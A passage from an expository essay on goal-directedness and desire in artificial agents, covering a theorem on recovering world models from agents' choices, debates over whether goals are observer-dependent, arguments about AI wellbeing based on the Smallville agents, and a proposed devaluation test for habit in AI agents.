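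The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose that pressing a lever produces a pellet 70 per cent of the time, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer offers the agent two goals for its next ten presses, to get more than *k* pellets or to get *k* or fewer, and has it signal its choice with its first act. When *k* is 6, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance of success. When *k* is 7, it chooses "7 or fewer", which has a 62 per cent chance. The observer learns from this switch that the probability of a pellet is about 0.7.

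If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the one that the observer recovers, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an agent with a δ of 0.2 and an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.035 if it can handle goals of 501 steps. The bound is less informative about rare events. If the event has a probability of 0.01, an agent that handles goals of 51 steps could be wrong by 0.022, more than twice the probability, so it might not have learned that the event can happen.

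Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent's choices are always perfect, they need not reveal any of these probabilities. The agent can pick the act more likely to work without representing how likely either is. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rat trained to press one lever for one food must have a model of the box.

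In practice, an agent may handle most goals well and fail completely at others, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained such agents in a simulated world of 20 states and 5 acts, and still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem is about the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent produces them. A table in Block's style listing a good act for every goal and every history would satisfy the assumptions, and an observer could recover the same probabilities from it. The same is true of one of Suppes's learners if its training covered all those goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows. They also leave open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole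 state of the world, which is the usual situation outside games and simulations.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied a version of the goal-directed criterion to machines in 2023. He argued that artificial systems that learn from reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead through a model of their environment can act for reasons. The Sokoban network would plausibly belong to the second group if the search that Bush and colleagues found inside it counts as using a model.

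Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that claims about a system's goals can be objective. They criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if the maze has no cheese, wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues therefore assign a score of zero for any goal the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether a system can affect a goal still depends on how the observer describes the situation.

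It can also be unclear which goal to test. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If there is a second mouse, each mouse may act on a guess about what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, because investigators still have to decide beforehand which internal states count as goals. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well an observer's model fits the system.

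Experiments can answer some of these questions. An experimenter can let the mouse eat its fill of other food and see whether it still runs to the cheese, or replace the cheese with a different kind. The results may never narrow the goal down to one exact description, but they can rule out many. The observer's choice of model doesn't decide everything either. Bush and colleagues chose what to alter in the Sokoban network, but whether it then took the longer route depended on the network.

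An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures what an agent can do before testing its goals. It then changes the agent's grid world in ways that leave the task equally hard, and uses probes to look for information about the goal. Measuring ability first also matters in devaluation tests, because a machine that keeps working for a worthless outcome may, like a rat, be confused rather than acting from habit.

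### From desire to welfare

If machines have desires, it might matter morally whether those desires are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. The paper focuses on language agents, which combine a language model with a memory, written goals and a procedure for making plans.

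Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals. A program records the agent's observations as sentences, and the language model uses the important ones to write a plan for the next day. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting the residents, asked what they would like to do, and included their suggestions in its plans.

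Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several theories of belief and desire to this agent. Some philosophers think that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Others, including Dennett, attribute wants when doing so makes sense of behaviour. The party-planner seems to qualify on both views. Fodor's stricter theory requires inner representations that can be true or false and that cause behaviour in the ways everyday psychology describes. The sentences in the agent's memory seem to meet this condition. The agent may not qualify under theories that tie desire to conscious pleasure or to the details of human psychology.

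The next step depends on what makes a life go well. If satisfying desires does, and the agent really wants the party to succeed, then a successful party is good for the agent. On another theory, knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, and an agent might have those too. If only felt pleasure counts, the argument is much weaker. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness, but they don't claim to have proved that any machine has wellbeing. They conclude that our uncertainty about this should change how we treat these systems.

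The argument depends on the difference between habits and goal-directed action. The philosopher Chris Heathwood thinks that wellbeing consists in satisfied desires, but he counts only desires for things that really attract us, not mere dispositions to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest drawing this line by asking whether an act results from reasoning towards an aim. Habits would then contribute nothing to wellbeing, and a machine made only of stimulus-response links would have no desires that count towards it.

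A sentence in a file is also not a desire just because it contains the word "desire". An experimenter could delete the sentence about the party, or leave it in and add that the party has become pointless, and see whether the agent stops inviting people. If the agent went on inviting people either way, the sentence would not be functioning as a desire. The language model might instead be continuing a story about someone organising a party.

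### Spoiling the outcome for an artificial agent

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation test for artificial agents but don't report having run it. They want to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak goal-directed control and overly strong habits.

In their design, an agent learns which responses to various cues earn rewards. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless. The test gives no feedback, for the same reason that experimenters withhold sucrose from rats. If excessive habit is the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding for the worthless outcome, and it should still have information about which response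 earns which outcome. If goal-directed control is weak, both copies should keep responding, and both should have less information about the outcomes.

The rat experiments suggest adding a second response that earns the agent a different outcome, and also changing where a response leads. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the early animal experiments changed only the rewards, so a successor representation could account for their results.

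A language model's training text includes many descriptions of people who stop working for things they no longer want, and of people who can't break a habit. Unlike a rat, the model could therefore produce either pattern by continuing the kind of text it learned from. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had ruled out this explanation with a test.

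In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked language models from other companies to predict how a *person* would score after reading the same texts. The models predicted both the rise and the fall, and how large each would be. GPT-4's scores therefore don't show whether it was in a state like anxiety or was giving the answers that usually follow such texts.

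The same method could be part of a devaluation test. If other models predict from a description of the procedure that the agent will stop responding, stopping is weak evidence that the agent's own training gave it a goal. Another control is an untrained copy of the agent that receives only a written account of the training, which Schulz and Scheuber call a told copy. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the experimenter can't credit the result to the training. This comparison works only if the copy can use written descriptions, so the experimenter has to check that first.

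Even with these controls, reward might have strengthened a character that the model learned from text, such as a stubborn worker or an addict. An experimenter could test for this by asking a copy of the model from before the reward training to play the character and seeing whether it responds in the same way.

How much imitation matters depends on what the test is for. Schulz and Scheuber want to know whether a machine shares a particular process with people, and a good imitation could easily mislead them. Imitation is less of a problem if the test is only meant to show whether an agent's acts depend on the present value of their outcomes. An agent that learned from novels to abandon worthless projects, and now does so whenever a project becomes worthless, does respond to the value of its outcomes. But the goal might belong to a character the model is playing, and could disappear when the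 instructions describe a different character.

In the most informative part of the proposed test, the experimenter would silence the agent's direct pathway from cue to response, much as damage to parts of a rat's brain can remove one kind of control and leave another. If habit was overriding what the agent knew, the agent should then stop working for the worthless outcome, but if goal-directed control was weak, silencing the pathway shouldn't help. The agent receives the same text before and after the change, so what it read can't explain a difference in its behaviour. But this test is possible only if investigators can find separate pathways for habit and goal-directed control, and a language model may not have them.
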